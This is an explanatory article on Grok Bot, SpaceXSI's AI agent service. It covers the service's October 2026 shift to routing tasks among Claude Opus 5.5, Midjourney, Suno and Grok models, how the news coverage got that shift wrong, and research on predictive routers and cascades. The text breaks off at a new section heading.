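# Grok Bot's switch to routing tasks among Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney, Suno and Grok models

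## Grok Bot, the company behind it and what a model router is

Grok Bot is an AI agent service from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which bought Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as processing an invoice or replying to a support ticket, whereas a chatbot mostly answers questions. The service opened as a beta on August 11, 2026. On October 7, Musk said Grok Bot would use the best model for each task, including models from other companies, instead of relying only on the company's Grok models.

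### Bots and their shared computer

A user creates one or more Bots, each a named agent with its own role and conversations. A person might keep one for the inbox and another for expenses. The user messages a Bot from a desktop or phone app, and the Bot works on a cloud computer, which is a machine in a data center that the user reaches over the internet. According to *The Ultimate Guide to Grok Bot* (Beliūnas, 2026), the machine has a browser, a file system and a terminal, which is a window for typed commands.

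All of a user's Bots share this one machine so that they can hand work to each other using common files, browser sessions and logins, according to SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions*, the help page for the product. Each Bot has its own screen, so several can work at once. But if the user signs in to an email account for the inbox Bot, the expenses Bot can reach that account too. Giving a Bot a narrow role does not by itself limit what it can open, and SpaceXSI warns users not to treat separate Bots as a security boundary. The files and logins a Bot used may also stay on the shared machine after the Bot is deleted.

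Each Bot keeps its own memory of the user's preferences and earlier work, but all Bots can access a few facts, such as the user's name and time zone.

The work continues when the user closes the laptop, because it runs in the data center. A Bot needs permission to run a command on the user's own desktop, and by default the app asks each time.

Bots do much of their work on ordinary websites. If a service offers no special connection for software, a Bot can open the site in its browser and click through it as a person would. McAteer (2026), in *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity*, describes connecting Freshdesk, a customer-support program, just by logging in, and then setting up a Bot to check for new tickets every fifteen minutes. But some sites block traffic from cloud computers or require a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and the Bot is then supposed to hand that step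 to the user.

A repeated job, like McAteer's ticket check, can become a routine, which is a workflow that belongs to one Bot and runs on a schedule or after some event. Some users can also record themselves doing a browser task for up to ten minutes. The Bot turns the recording into draft instructions that they can review and test before scheduling them.

SpaceXAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), describes a hand-off between Bots inside the company. An engineering Bot reproduces a fault in a product, files a ticket and passes the repair to a debugging Bot. Staff often put one Bot in charge of the rest so that they deal with one agent instead of eight.

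Sources differ on how often a Bot stops to ask for approval. Digital Matters' *What Is Grok Bot?* (2026) describes agents that stop before sending, publishing, paying or deleting. SpaceXSI says on its help page only that sensitive actions can stop for approval, depending on the tool, the risk and the user's own rules. It advises users to add rules for sending, deleting and purchasing. Without such a rule, a Bot may make a payment without asking. When a routine asks for approval and nobody answers, the request expires after about half an hour.

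SpaceXSI (2026), which sells Grok Bot, reported that its own customer-support team used it to take on 175 percent more tickets without hiring anyone. At first, Grok Bot could write only internal notes, and a human had to approve every change it made. After some tuning, it resolved tickets for as little as 20 to 30 cents each, compared with the $1 to $4 the company says AI support tools usually charge. The company also estimates that it might otherwise have hired 200 people. All of these figures come from the company about its own product.

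Grok Bot is a separate product from the Grok chat app. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists five products under the Grok name: the chat assistant, the coding tool Grok Build, Grok Bot for office work, an interface for developers and the Grok Origin code repository for agents. The company's language models are also called Grok. The chat app and Grok Bot have long had separate usage limits, so someone who reached the limit on one could still use the other. On the newest plan, The X Subscription, they share one weekly allowance.

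### From beta to version 1.0

Grok Bot started as an internal prototype, and the company released it after its own sales, marketing, operations and engineering teams had adopted it. At first only subscribers to three expensive plans could use it: SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium. *Grok Bot is an all-new iPhone and Mac app from SpaceXAI* (Hall, 2026) reported that it launched on Mac, iPhone, Windows and Linux, with Android to follow.

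Grok Bot became available on more Cursor plans on August 21, and by August 26, according to Beliūnas, every paid Cursor and SuperGrok plan included it. In fifteen days, the lowest price for access had fallen from $200 a month to $20. Large companies could only join a waitlist at launch. Their version came in early September, and an administrator has to switch it on.

From the start, the company wanted to move away from the chat session, which begins when the user types and ends when the user leaves. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) explains that a roster of Bots replaced the usual list of past chats, and that some work should begin without a prompt. Version 1.0, which came out on November 2, went further. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) describes Bots that notice unfinished work and offer to take it on, as well as improvements to Team Bots,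 which several colleagues can use together in Slack or Microsoft Teams.

### xAI, SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI

The business behind Grok Bot had three names in 2026. Musk founded xAI in 2023 and sold it to SpaceX in February 2026. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) calls the deal unconventional because Musk was chief executive of both companies.

In May Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and that its products would carry the name SpaceXAI. Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026) reported the news along with a deal that gave Anthropic, a competing AI company, the use of a SpaceX supercomputer. According to Gizmodo, xAI's account on X did not switch to the new name until July 6, by which time SpaceX had become a publicly traded company.

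The SpaceXAI name lasted three months. On October 4 Musk posted that the company would become SpaceXSI, and Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) linked the change to President Trump's push to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By October 22 the company was announcing a partner program under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence. The October 27 version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) names the contracting company as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company with its main office in Austin, Texas.

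The company has also put the new name on at least one older page. Its customer support article is dated September 22, twelve days before Musk's post, but uses the name SpaceXSI throughout. The name on a company page is therefore a poor guide to when the company wrote it.

### Cursor and Grok Build

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI. Its maker was Anysphere, though most people called the company Cursor too. In April 2026 Cursor and Musk's AI business agreed to develop AI together. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, the deal let SpaceXAI either invest $10 billion in Cursor or buy it for $60 billion. In July the two released Grok 4.5, a language model they had trained jointly.

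SpaceX chose to buy Cursor with its own shares and completed the purchase on August 14. 凤凰网, citing SpaceX's filings with the US securities regulator, reports that the $60 billion valuation determined how many SpaceX shares Cursor's owners received. It also reports, from the same filings, that Cursor brought SpaceX $608 million in revenue between the closing and the end of September.

Grok Bot came out three days before the two companies combined. Hall described it as a joint release, and Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* noted at the time that it used Cursor's sign-in and privacy modes. This history is probably why Grok Bot runs on Cursor accounts. Cursor already had logins, billing and team administration for customers who paid to use AI agents, and a new product could use them immediately.

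Grok Bot relies on a user's Cursor account for more than login. The Cursor account's settings determine whether the user's data may train models. On the older Cursor plans, Cursor also meters Grok Bot and bills for extra use. Deleting a Grok Bot account also deletes the Cursor account.

On November 30, SpaceXSI renamed the Cursor app Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) and reports from several other outlets. The name is confusing because xAI had already used it in May for its first coding agent. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) described that release as an attempt to catch up with Claude, Anthropic's AI.

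Faisal (2026) reports in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* that the Cursor desktop app becomes the Grok Build desktop app. The earlier Grok Build, which runs in a terminal, becomes its companion and now uses Cursor's agent harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. SpaceXSI also rewrote the desktop app and says the new version runs at three to ten times the speed of the old one. Models from other companies still work in it. Grok Bot's help page, which SpaceXSI last updated on November 12, still uses the term "Cursor account".

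### Back-end models, tokens and routers

Grok Bot and Cursor are products built around AI models, not models themselves. A product's back-end model is the model that handles users' requests. A company can replace it without changing how the app looks, and users may not see which model is in use.

Grok 4.7 is a first-party model for Grok Bot, a language model made by SpaceXSI in the same line as Grok 4.5, which Cursor helped to train. Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno come from third parties. Claude Opus 5.5 is a language model from Anthropic that writes text and computer code and can work as an agent. Midjourney generates images from written descriptions, and Suno generates songs from them.

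One company's software reaches another company's model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format that lets one program send a request to another and get the result back. Sellers of language models usually charge for these requests by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of a longer one. Grok 4.6, the model before Grok 4.7, cost from $2 per million tokens of input and $6 per million tokens of output, according to the technology site tbreak. At those starting prices, a Bot using Grok 4.6 would spend 20 cents to read 100,000 tokens of email and 3 cents to write 5,000 tokens of replies.

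A model router is software that selects which model handles a request. If a café owner asks a Bot for an opening-day announcement, a poster and a jingle, a router could send the announcement to a language model, the poster to Midjourney and the jingle to Suno. The owner would get all three in one conversation without opening an account elsewhere.

The poster and the jingle are easy to route because each needs a model that can produce that medium. The announcement is harder because Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 can both write it. Before either starts, the router has to estimate which would do it better and whether the difference is worth the price. SpaceXSI does not let Grok Bot's users, including the café owner, choose the model, and the app does not show which one did the work.

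## What Musk announced and what was already running

In September 2026 SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7, its newest language model. According to tbreak, the company had trained it to work with Grok Bot's harness, so Grok Bot was an obvious place to use it. *Grok Bot Is Now a Model Router* (Dellinger, 2026) notes that SpaceX had called the model competitive with the best at coding and knowledge work a couple of weeks before Musk brought in rival models. One of those rivals, Claude Opus 5.5, also came out in September.

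### Musk's two posts

Musk announced the change on X in a post that begins, "Going forward, @SpaceX will use the best back end model for any given task". He gives Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney, Suno and "other leading APIs" as examples and ends with the criterion for choosing a model, "Whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome." Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, quotes both sentences and notes that Musk did not say which tasks would go to which outside model.

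The post appeared at 06:46 UTC on October 7, which was 11:46 p.m. on October 6 in California, according to the time X encodes in the post's ID number. Tesla North, which reported 11:46 p.m. on October 6, and tbreak, which reported October 7, were therefore both right. 송 (2026), in the Korean news report *머스크 그록 봇, 모든 봇을 경쟁사 클로드 오푸스 5.5로 구동…미드저니·Suno도 거명*, notes that the time zone is unclear.

Musk's post is in the future tense and gives no start date. He may have meant that the policy applied at once, since "going forward" usually means "from now on". The post also mentions the company but not Grok Bot. The connection to Grok Bot came eighteen minutes later (again going by the post numbers), when a Grok Bot team member who posts as lauren wrote, "Grok Bot is getting an upgrade!"

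About eight hours after the first post, Musk wrote, "Simple questions will route to small, fast models," and added that questions with complex answers will go to large ones. He again used the future tense, and he named no company. The first post suggests that a task goes to whichever model does it best, while the second suggests that the difficulty of the question decides the size of the model. These are different criteria, since a small model might get an easy question because it is faster, even if its answer is no better than a large model's.

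Tesla North counted 35.9 million views and more than 4,500 replies on the first post. Many articles therefore rely on that post alone. One of them, *Grok Bot just got a lot smarter thanks to Anthropic's Claude* (Hall, 2026), appeared on the Apple news site 9to5Mac two minutes before Musk's second post.

The day before the announcement, users reported trouble reaching Grok on the web and on their phones. Constantin mentions this, citing the newspaper City AM, and says SpaceXAI gave no official cause. The timing alone does not show that the two events were related.

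### What staff said was already running

Musk wrote about the switch as a future change, but staff described it as already under way. According to 송, lauren also wrote on October 7 that all Bots run on Opus 5.5 and that a Bot can start cloud agents on any model available in Cursor. A cloud agent is a separate coding agent that works in the user's Cursor account. 송 takes lauren's statement to mean that Claude had become the base model for every Bot, rather than a model Grok Bot would use only occasionally for specialized tasks.

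A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *马斯克放大招* (2026), gives a slightly different account, in which lauren confirmed that the Bot itself would run on Opus 5.5 and that the company had started releasing the change in batches. If so, some users probably had Claude on October 7 while others were still waiting, and "all Bots" refers to the planned full release.

The two reports look like translations of the same posts, since both follow the statement about Opus 5.5 with the same remark about cloud agents. They confirm that someone on the team made the statement, but they are not two separate observations of Claude working in the product.

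Hall reported that Grok Bot could use Claude Opus 5.5 "as of today", meaning October 7, which is the clearest date for the start of public access. But the article relies on lauren's "upgrade" post rather than a test of the product, and tbreak's report of the same date cites 9to5Mac. Much of the early evidence therefore comes from one employee, who works on the product and had reason to know. The evidence is decent, but weaker than the number of articles suggests.

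SpaceXAI staff used the combination before the public did. 凤凰网 quotes a product lead, akshaya, as saying that the team had run Opus 5.5 internally for some time with "stunning" results (translated). In her example, akshaya mentioned a feature request to a Bot during a customer call, and the Bot acted on it within seconds. 9to5Mac covered the release of Opus 5.5 on September 22, so "some time" can hardly mean more than about two weeks before Musk's post, unless Anthropic gave SpaceXAI early access. The example is the company's anecdote about its own product and doesn't include a comparison with Grok 4.7 on the same request.

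lauren's statement is hard to reconcile with Musk's, because if every Bot runs on Opus 5.5, there is little left to route. Opus 5.5 may run the main Bot, which talks to the user and plans the work, while the cloud agents that the Bot starts can use other models. 凤凰网 describes roughly this arrangement. But it does not fit Musk's second post very well, because a simple question to a Bot would still go to Opus 5.5 instead of a small, fast model. Alternatively, lauren may have described a first stage, in which one model replaced another, before the router was added. The later documentation fits this second explanation better, although it does not date the start of sorting by task.

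凤凰网 wrote on October 9 that the company had already built Midjourney and Suno into Grok Bot, but the staff statements it relays, from lauren and akshaya, concern only Opus 5.5. Hall also reported only Claude as available. For images and music, the evidence from that week is mainly Musk's promise.

### What the company documented

The product changelog did not record the switch at first. *Grok Bot and Claude* (2026), an audit by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, searched it on October 10 and found no instance of "Claude", "Opus", "Anthropic" or "model" in the newest entry, for version 0.68.1.

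The company did log much smaller changes. 송 lists several from the changelog, including formatted emails, searches of the Gmail spam folder and a larger screen for the Bots' computer, up from 1280×800 to 1920×1200 pixels. The new model is not in the changelog, possibly because the changelog lists app versions and the company can change a back-end model on its servers without releasing a new version.

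송 wrote on October 8 that the only public basis for the change was posts by Musk and staff, with no official product page. Two days later, The Stochastic Parrot cited better evidence than the posts, a Cursor help article that described the routing as the way Grok Bot works. The article had no date, so the company may have published it in those two days, or 송 may have missed it.

In the November 12 version of its list of frequently asked questions, SpaceXSI writes in the present tense that Grok Bot picks the model "most likely to deliver the best outcome" for each task, nearly the same phrase Musk used on October 7. The choice can differ from one request to the next. The model can be SpaceXSI's own or one from an outside provider on the company's list of sub-processors, which are companies that may handle customers' data on its behalf.

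On the same page, the company tells users that routing a task to Opus 5.5 does not change what they pay per token. This is much stronger evidence than the October posts, because a company has little reason to explain the price of something its product does not do, and customers can hold it to what it writes about billing. The page does not show how often Grok Bot uses Opus 5.5, and it does not name Midjourney or Suno. By mid-November, the company had documented the general policy and one of Musk's three examples on its main help page.

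The page also casts doubt on lauren's statement that "all Bots run on Opus 5.5". If the model can be a first-party one and can change between requests, then not every Bot ran solely on Opus 5.5 in November. Either the company changed the arrangement after the first week, or the statement was a simplification from the start.

### Errors in the coverage

The Stochastic Parrot compared thirteen headlines with the text of the announcement and rated seven as supported, five as stretched and one as unsupported. The ratings came from Claude Opus 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the story, so the exact counts call for some caution. Readers can still check the individual mistakes against Musk's posts and the documentation.

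Some headlines confused Grok Bot with the Grok chat app. In *Elon Musk dobla las manos y confirma que usará la IA*, Miranda (2026) writes in the headline that Musk will use rivals' AI "en Grok", although the article's summary correctly names Grok Bot. Dellinger's article includes the line "Grok now speaks Claude." Musk made this mistake easier to make by writing about SpaceX as a whole. In lauren's post and on the help page, however, the change applies to Grok Bot, which the company treats as a separate app. Neither source is evidence that people chatting with Grok in October were talking to Claude.

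Other articles gave the impression that SpaceX had dropped its own models. Hall wrote that Grok Bot would use Claude "instead of" the less capable models from SpaceXAI and Cursor. The French article *Grok Bot* (Rakt, 2026) says that Grok Bot will not depend on Grok models, which could mean either that it will stop using them or that it will use others as well. Hall's reading was reasonable on the day, since it matched lauren's statement that all Bots run on Opus 5.5. But it does not match Musk's post, which adds outside models and removes none, or the November help page, which still lists first-party models.

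Dellinger was more careful, writing that Grok 4.7 was "presumably" one of the options, though Musk had not specified it. Dellinger also saw no sign that SpaceX would stop developing models, since Musk had predicted a few weeks earlier that Grok 5 would overtake every competitor.

A third mistake was to report that each company's models had a fixed job. 凤凰网 reported that Grok Bot sends very hard coding and complex long texts to Opus 5.5, design to Midjourney and soundtracks to Suno. Android Headlines similarly gave Claude "heavy reasoning and coding", but The Stochastic Parrot could not find that assignment in any of the documents it collected. Musk published no such list. Suno is a safe guess for music because, as tbreak noted, SpaceXAI had no music model of its own. The claim that particular language tasks go to Opus 5.5 has less support. Musk wrote in his second post that harder questions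 go to larger models, but Opus 5.5 may not be the only large model available, and SpaceXSI's help page doesn't reserve any kind of work for it.

Grok Bot had been open to the public since August, and it had 418,000 users in the week that ended on September 14, according to Bloomberg figures that 송 relays. It was easy to mistake for a new customer-service product because the company had published its account of Grok Bot's use in customer support only two weeks before Musk's post, and Tesla North listed support-ticket handling among the recent additions when it covered the post.

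The main claims about the switch have different kinds of support:

| Claim | Source | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX will use the best model for each task, including Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno | Musk, quoted by Constantin | October 7 | Announced |
| Simple questions will go to small models and complex ones to large models | Musk, quoted by Dellinger | October 7 | Announced |
| All Bots run on Opus 5.5 | lauren, relayed by 송 | October 7 | Stated by staff |
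| The company is releasing Opus 5.5 in batches | lauren, relayed by 凤凰网 | Reported October 9 | Stated by staff |
| Staff used Opus 5.5 in Grok Bot before the public did | akshaya, relayed by 凤凰网 | Reported October 9 | Stated by staff |
| Grok Bot picks a first-party or third-party model for each task, and Opus 5.5 is one of them | SpaceXSI | November 12 | Documented |
| Grok 4.7 is one of the models Grok Bot can choose | Dellinger | October 7 | Inferred |
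| Opus 5.5 gets the hardest coding and the complex long texts | 凤凰网 | October 9 | Inferred |

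## How model routers choose, and what tests of them show

SpaceXSI says Grok Bot's routing aims for the best outcome for each task, but it has published little about how the routing works. Most model routers follow one of two designs. A predictive router picks a model before any model runs. A cascade runs a cheap model first, then a stronger one only if the result looks poor.

### Predicting which model will do best

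For each request, a predictive router makes two estimates about every model it can use: how likely the model is to do the job well, and how much it will cost. The router then picks the model with the highest value of

q(m, x) − λ · c(m, x)

Here x is the request and m is one of the available models. The term q(m, x) is the estimated quality of m's answer to x, usually the probability that the answer is correct, and c(m, x) is the estimated cost of that answer. The operator sets λ (lambda), the amount of quality they would give up to save one unit of cost.

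For the café owner's opening-day announcement, a small model might have a 90 percent chance of writing a good one and cost 1 unit, while a large model might have a 95 percent chance and cost 10. If λ is 0.001, the small model scores 0.90 − 0.001 = 0.899 and the large one 0.95 − 0.010 = 0.940, so the router picks the large model. If λ is 0.01 and the router's estimates stay the same, the scores are 0.89 and 0.85, so it picks the small one.

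When λ is zero, the router ignores cost and always picks the model it expects to do best. As λ grows without limit, it sends everything to the cheapest model. According to the proofs in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024), an operator with a fixed budget can find a value of λ between these extremes that spends exactly that budget. Taken literally, Musk's promise of the best outcome would mean setting λ to zero.

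The cost estimate can also be wrong, because a model with a low price per token may use a lot of tokens. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes a router built at Microsoft for eight language models. The model with the lowest list price, Qwen-3.5-9B, cost 23 percent more per request than GPT-5-nano because it used more tokens. The router therefore uses each model's average observed cost instead of its list price.

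### Letting a cheap model try first

In a cascade, a cheap model answers the request and the system scores the answer. If the score reaches a set threshold, the user gets that answer; otherwise, the request goes to a stronger, more expensive model. Raising the threshold catches more mistakes but sends more requests to the expensive model.

The score often comes from the cheap model itself. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and low probabilities suggest uncertainty. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested five such scores and four learned ones, with eight models and five sets of test questions. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same cost. Allowing up to five models added at most 0.43 points, probably because a low score often marks a question that is hard for every model, so later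 models get it wrong too.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) credits a system called FrugalGPT with making cascades popular and lists RouteLLM among the early routers that learned to choose a model in advance. It also notes that using a cascade means paying for the small model on every request, while a predictive router avoids that cost when it sends a request straight to the large model.

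Another drawback of a cascade for agents is that it checks the cheap model's work only after the work is done. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an agent that should buy 150 shares but orders 1,500. A stronger model can redo a poor draft, but a check made after the order has gone through is too late to prevent the mistake.

### A worked example

Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per task and a large one costs 10, and that 30 of 100 tasks are hard. The large model gets all 100 right, while the small model gets only the 70 easy ones right.

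| Method | Calculation | Cost | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model for everything | 100 × 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Small model for everything | 100 × 1 | 100 | 30 |
| Perfect predictive router | 70 × 1 + 30 × 10 | 370 | 0 |
| Cascade with a perfect check | 100 × 1 + 30 × 10 | 400 | 0 |
| Router that mistakes 3 hard tasks for easy ones | 73 × 1 + 27 × 10 | 343 | 3 |
| Router that mistakes 3 easy tasks for hard ones | 67 × 1 + 33 × 10 | 397 | 0 |

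The cascade costs 30 units more than the perfect router because the small model first tries and fails at 30 tasks. The router that misses three hard tasks is cheaper than the perfect one, so it would look better to an operator who checked only the bill. Sending three easy tasks to the larger model costs the operator 27 extra units but does the user no harm. A claim that a router saves money therefore means little without knowing how often its users get wrong answers.

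The savings also depend on the mix of tasks. If 95 of the 100 tasks were hard, the cascade would cost 1,050, which is more than using the large model for everything. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports results for a cascade in which a cheap model compares pairs of answers and sends the doubtful ones to GPT-6. On one set, it sent 31 percent of the pairs to GPT-6, and the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41 percent of the price. On another set, where the cheap model was much weaker, the cascade had to send 74 percent to match GPT-6's accuracy and saved only a quarter of the price.

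### How a router learns to choose

The simplest routers follow rules that a programmer wrote. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found that ten of them use several models, mostly to save money. Aider, for example, has a weaker model write summaries and the short notes that accompany code changes. A rule like this is enough to route the café owner's poster or jingle, but not the announcement, because more than one model can write it.

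Other routers learn from examples. RouteLLM used preference data, records of which of two answers people liked better. Such data suit chat, where a question may have several good answers, but people can prefer a wrong answer.

Grading the answers avoids that problem when a request has a right answer. The developers send each example to every model, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a small model to predict the marks. Agarwal and colleagues did this with about 99,000 requests and eight models. The answers cost roughly $2,300 at list prices, and 70 percent of that went to the two most capable models. Their router needs retraining whenever the set of models changes. That could happen often for a service like Grok Bot, since Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 came out in the same month.

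### Simple routers do about as well as elaborate ones

One of the simplest learned routers, k-nearest neighbors (kNN), keeps a record of which models handled past requests well. For a new request, it finds the most similar past ones and picks the model that did best on them. Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, found that a well-tuned kNN router matched and often beat more complex routers.

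Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *The Routing Plateau*, with 21 routers and five sets of questions. In the main comparison they set λ to zero, so only accuracy counted. The best router averaged 77.01 percent and kNN averaged 76.95 percent. The top five methods differed by about 0.2 points, too little to call any of them better than the others. The weakest router with results on all five sets did much worse, averaging 66.12 percent.

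Lu and colleagues compared the best routers with an oracle, an imaginary router given advance information about which models will get each question right. The oracle scored between 10.6 and 29.4 points higher, depending on the set. The real routers had mostly learned which models are strong in general. They were much worse at identifying questions that a usually weaker model would get right and a stronger one would get wrong. Lu and colleagues then increased the training data to about 300,000 questions, used larger models to process them, and trained those models for routing. Together, these changes added 1.24 points on average.

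Routers differ more when cost is also considered. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers on 13 leading models and ten sets of questions, and compared them with GPT-5, the best single model in the group. The best routers were up to 4 percent more accurate than GPT-5, or matched it for 31.7 percent less money. Several others did worse than using GPT-5 for everything. Avengers-Pro, which had the best balance of cost and accuracy, uses a fairly simple method. It sorts questions into groups and uses the models that do well on each group.

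OpenRouter, a commercial service that offers automatic routing, scored 24.7 percent below GPT-5 in the same test. The result shows that a commercial router can do worse than one good model, but not how much of the gap came from bad routing, because OpenRouter chose from its own, larger set of models.

Li and colleagues also found that adding models brought diminishing gains, and that a few well-chosen models could beat a larger random selection. Together with the near-tie among routers, this suggests that the choice of models and the value of λ matter more than how sophisticated the router is. An operator could therefore tell users most of what they need to know by publishing those two things, even if it kept its routing method secret.

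### Why agents are harder to route

Many questions in these tests have a single answer that a grader can mark, but an agent's task has many steps, and an early mistake can spoil all the later ones.

Agarwal and colleagues built their router for such steps. It chooses a model each time the agent needs to call a tool, which means sending an instruction to another program, such as "place this order". On 9,746 test requests, the models it chose made the right calls 78.3 percent of the time. The best single model, GPT-5.3-chat, did so 75.6 percent of the time, and the router cost 59 percent less. A kNN router scored 76.5 percent at a slightly higher cost than Agarwal's router, and matched it on a set of tasks that neither had trained on. In a test with an earlier group of models, a router trained mainly on chat scored 5.3 points lower than one trained on tool calls, so experience from a chatbot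 is a poor basis for routing an agent.

A router also may not be able to judge from a request how hard the task is. If a user reports that a button does not work, the cause may be one mistyped word or a fault that runs through several parts of the program. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) lets a cheap model work on a coding task for three turns. A small model then reads the work so far and predicts whether the cheap model will succeed. If success looks unlikely, a stronger model starts over, because a model that reads another's reasoning tends to repeat the mistakes in it.

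Son and colleagues scored their router on a scale where 0 means no better than mixing the two models at random and 1 means the strong model's success rate at the cheap model's price. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model and Gemini 3 Pro as the strong one, the router scored 0.78. A version given only the task description scored about 0.63. Lu and colleagues had suggested the same approach, giving the router part of a model's attempt, to get past their plateau.

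Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, tested a simpler method. A small model gets up to two hours to produce a working repair, and if it fails, a large model starts from scratch. They simulated this cascade using recorded runs of both models on 466 software repairs. It cut the use of computing chips by 16.4 percent without solving fewer tasks, but raised the average time per task from 41.6 to 84.5 minutes. That may be fine for an overnight job but not for someone waiting at a screen.

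Zhou and colleagues also simulated a router that was given human experts' difficulty rating for each task. It saved 17.9 percent, hardly more than the cascade. A router that could predict the small model's successes would save more, because this one sent every task of medium difficulty to the small model, which solved only 36 percent of them in the full benchmark.

The cascade also had a very good check, because the benchmark includes tests that show whether a repair works. No such test exists for a reply to an angry customer, so a Bot doing office work would have to rely on a guess about quality, and some bad answers would get through. Even with the benchmark's tests, the cascade saved far less than the 60 percent in the worked example, where the small model never failed an easy task.

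Switching models mid-task has its own cost. At each step, an agent sends the model the history of the task so far. The model's provider can keep a processed copy of that text, called a cache, and charge less for reusing it. At the Claude prices that *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses as an example, cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. A different model has no cache of the conversation, so the whole history is charged at full price.

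Suppose a model charges 3 units to read a long history, or 0.3 if the history is in its cache. A rival charges 1 unit but has not cached the history yet. Switching to the rival therefore costs 1 unit instead of 0.3, although its list price is a third as high. Each later step costs 0.1 because the rival then has the history in its own cache. Ignoring the cost of replies and new text, the switch pays for itself on the fourth step after the switch, provided the router does not switch back.

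*TurnCost* (2026) notes that the paper on MTRouter, an earlier router for agents, acknowledges this loss but leaves it out of the cost calculation. Xue and colleagues built a router that tracks how much of the conversation is still in each model's cache. It matched the strongest model's quality at a cost up to 20.3 percent lower than that of the best competing router.

Switching models can still be worthwhile when it means losing the cache. Agarwal and colleagues replayed tasks of several turns with cache discounts included. A router that kept its current model for as long as it predicted that model would succeed cost 7.3 percent more than one that chose afresh each time, and was about as accurate. Choosing once at the start saved 19 percent but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Losing the cache probably mattered less in this test because the models' prices varied so widely. The cheapest model's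 full price for reading text was a fifth of the most expensive model's price for cached text, so switching to a cheaper model saved money even without a cache. The lost cache would matter more with two models closer in price.

### OpenAI's GPT-5 router

Many people first used a router, without choosing to, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the system had a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picked between them. The router's choice depended on the type of conversation, how complex the question was, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had asked for more effort, for example by writing "think hard about this".

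OpenAI kept training the router on signals including users' manual model switches, their preferences between answers, and measured correctness. Users who reached their limit got smaller versions of both models. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a newsletter article about the launch, lists the router's architecture as undisclosed.

Goldman (2025) explains in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that the router was meant to spare people a confusing menu of models. But OpenAI removed the older models at the same time. Willison (2025) pointed out in a blog post about the launch that OpenAI gave no notice. Once an account got GPT-5, models such as GPT-4o disappeared from it, and old conversations opened in the new system. Paying users could still select the reasoning model themselves.

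The router also failed on its first day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on August 8 that the "autoswitcher" had not worked for part of the previous day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber", as Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported. Users could not easily tell whether GPT-5 itself was weak or the router had failed to call a stronger model. Their complaints were partly about this fault and partly about losing models they liked, so they are not good evidence of how well the router chose when it worked.

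In the same post, which Willison reproduced, Altman promised that OpenAI would adjust when the router called the reasoning model, show more clearly which model was answering, and make it easier to select reasoning manually. He also said Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back. By August 12, OpenAI still used the router, but all paying users could choose GPT-4o from the menu, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

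Four months later, OpenAI stopped automatically switching most users to the reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes a release note of December 11, 2025, announcing the change for people on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. They now got GPT-5.2 Instant by default, even for complicated questions.

Gizmodo's headline presents the change as a way to save money. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts more weight on users' reluctance to wait for slow answers. Both explanations are plausible, because a reasoning model takes longer and uses more tokens. Either way, accuracy was not the only consideration. The formula with q and c leaves out waiting time, unless the operator treats it as part of the cost.

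OpenAI planned from the start to merge its fast model and its reasoning model into one. A more recent version of its help page suggests it has moved in that direction, since GPT-5.6 Luna is now the default model for free and Go users and also runs the "Think" option. OpenAI could do this because it made all the models involved. SpaceXSI cannot merge Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno into a model of its own, so Grok Bot will need a way to choose among them for as long as it uses them.

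## How Grok Bot assigns a task

SpaceXSI has given more detail about where a Grok Bot request goes than about how the service picks a model for it. xAI's *Grok Bot security*, last updated on November 23 and still on xAI's documentation site, describes the machines that handle a request and the limits on each. Its diagram describes the choice of back-end model only as "Cursor selects the model".

### How a request starts

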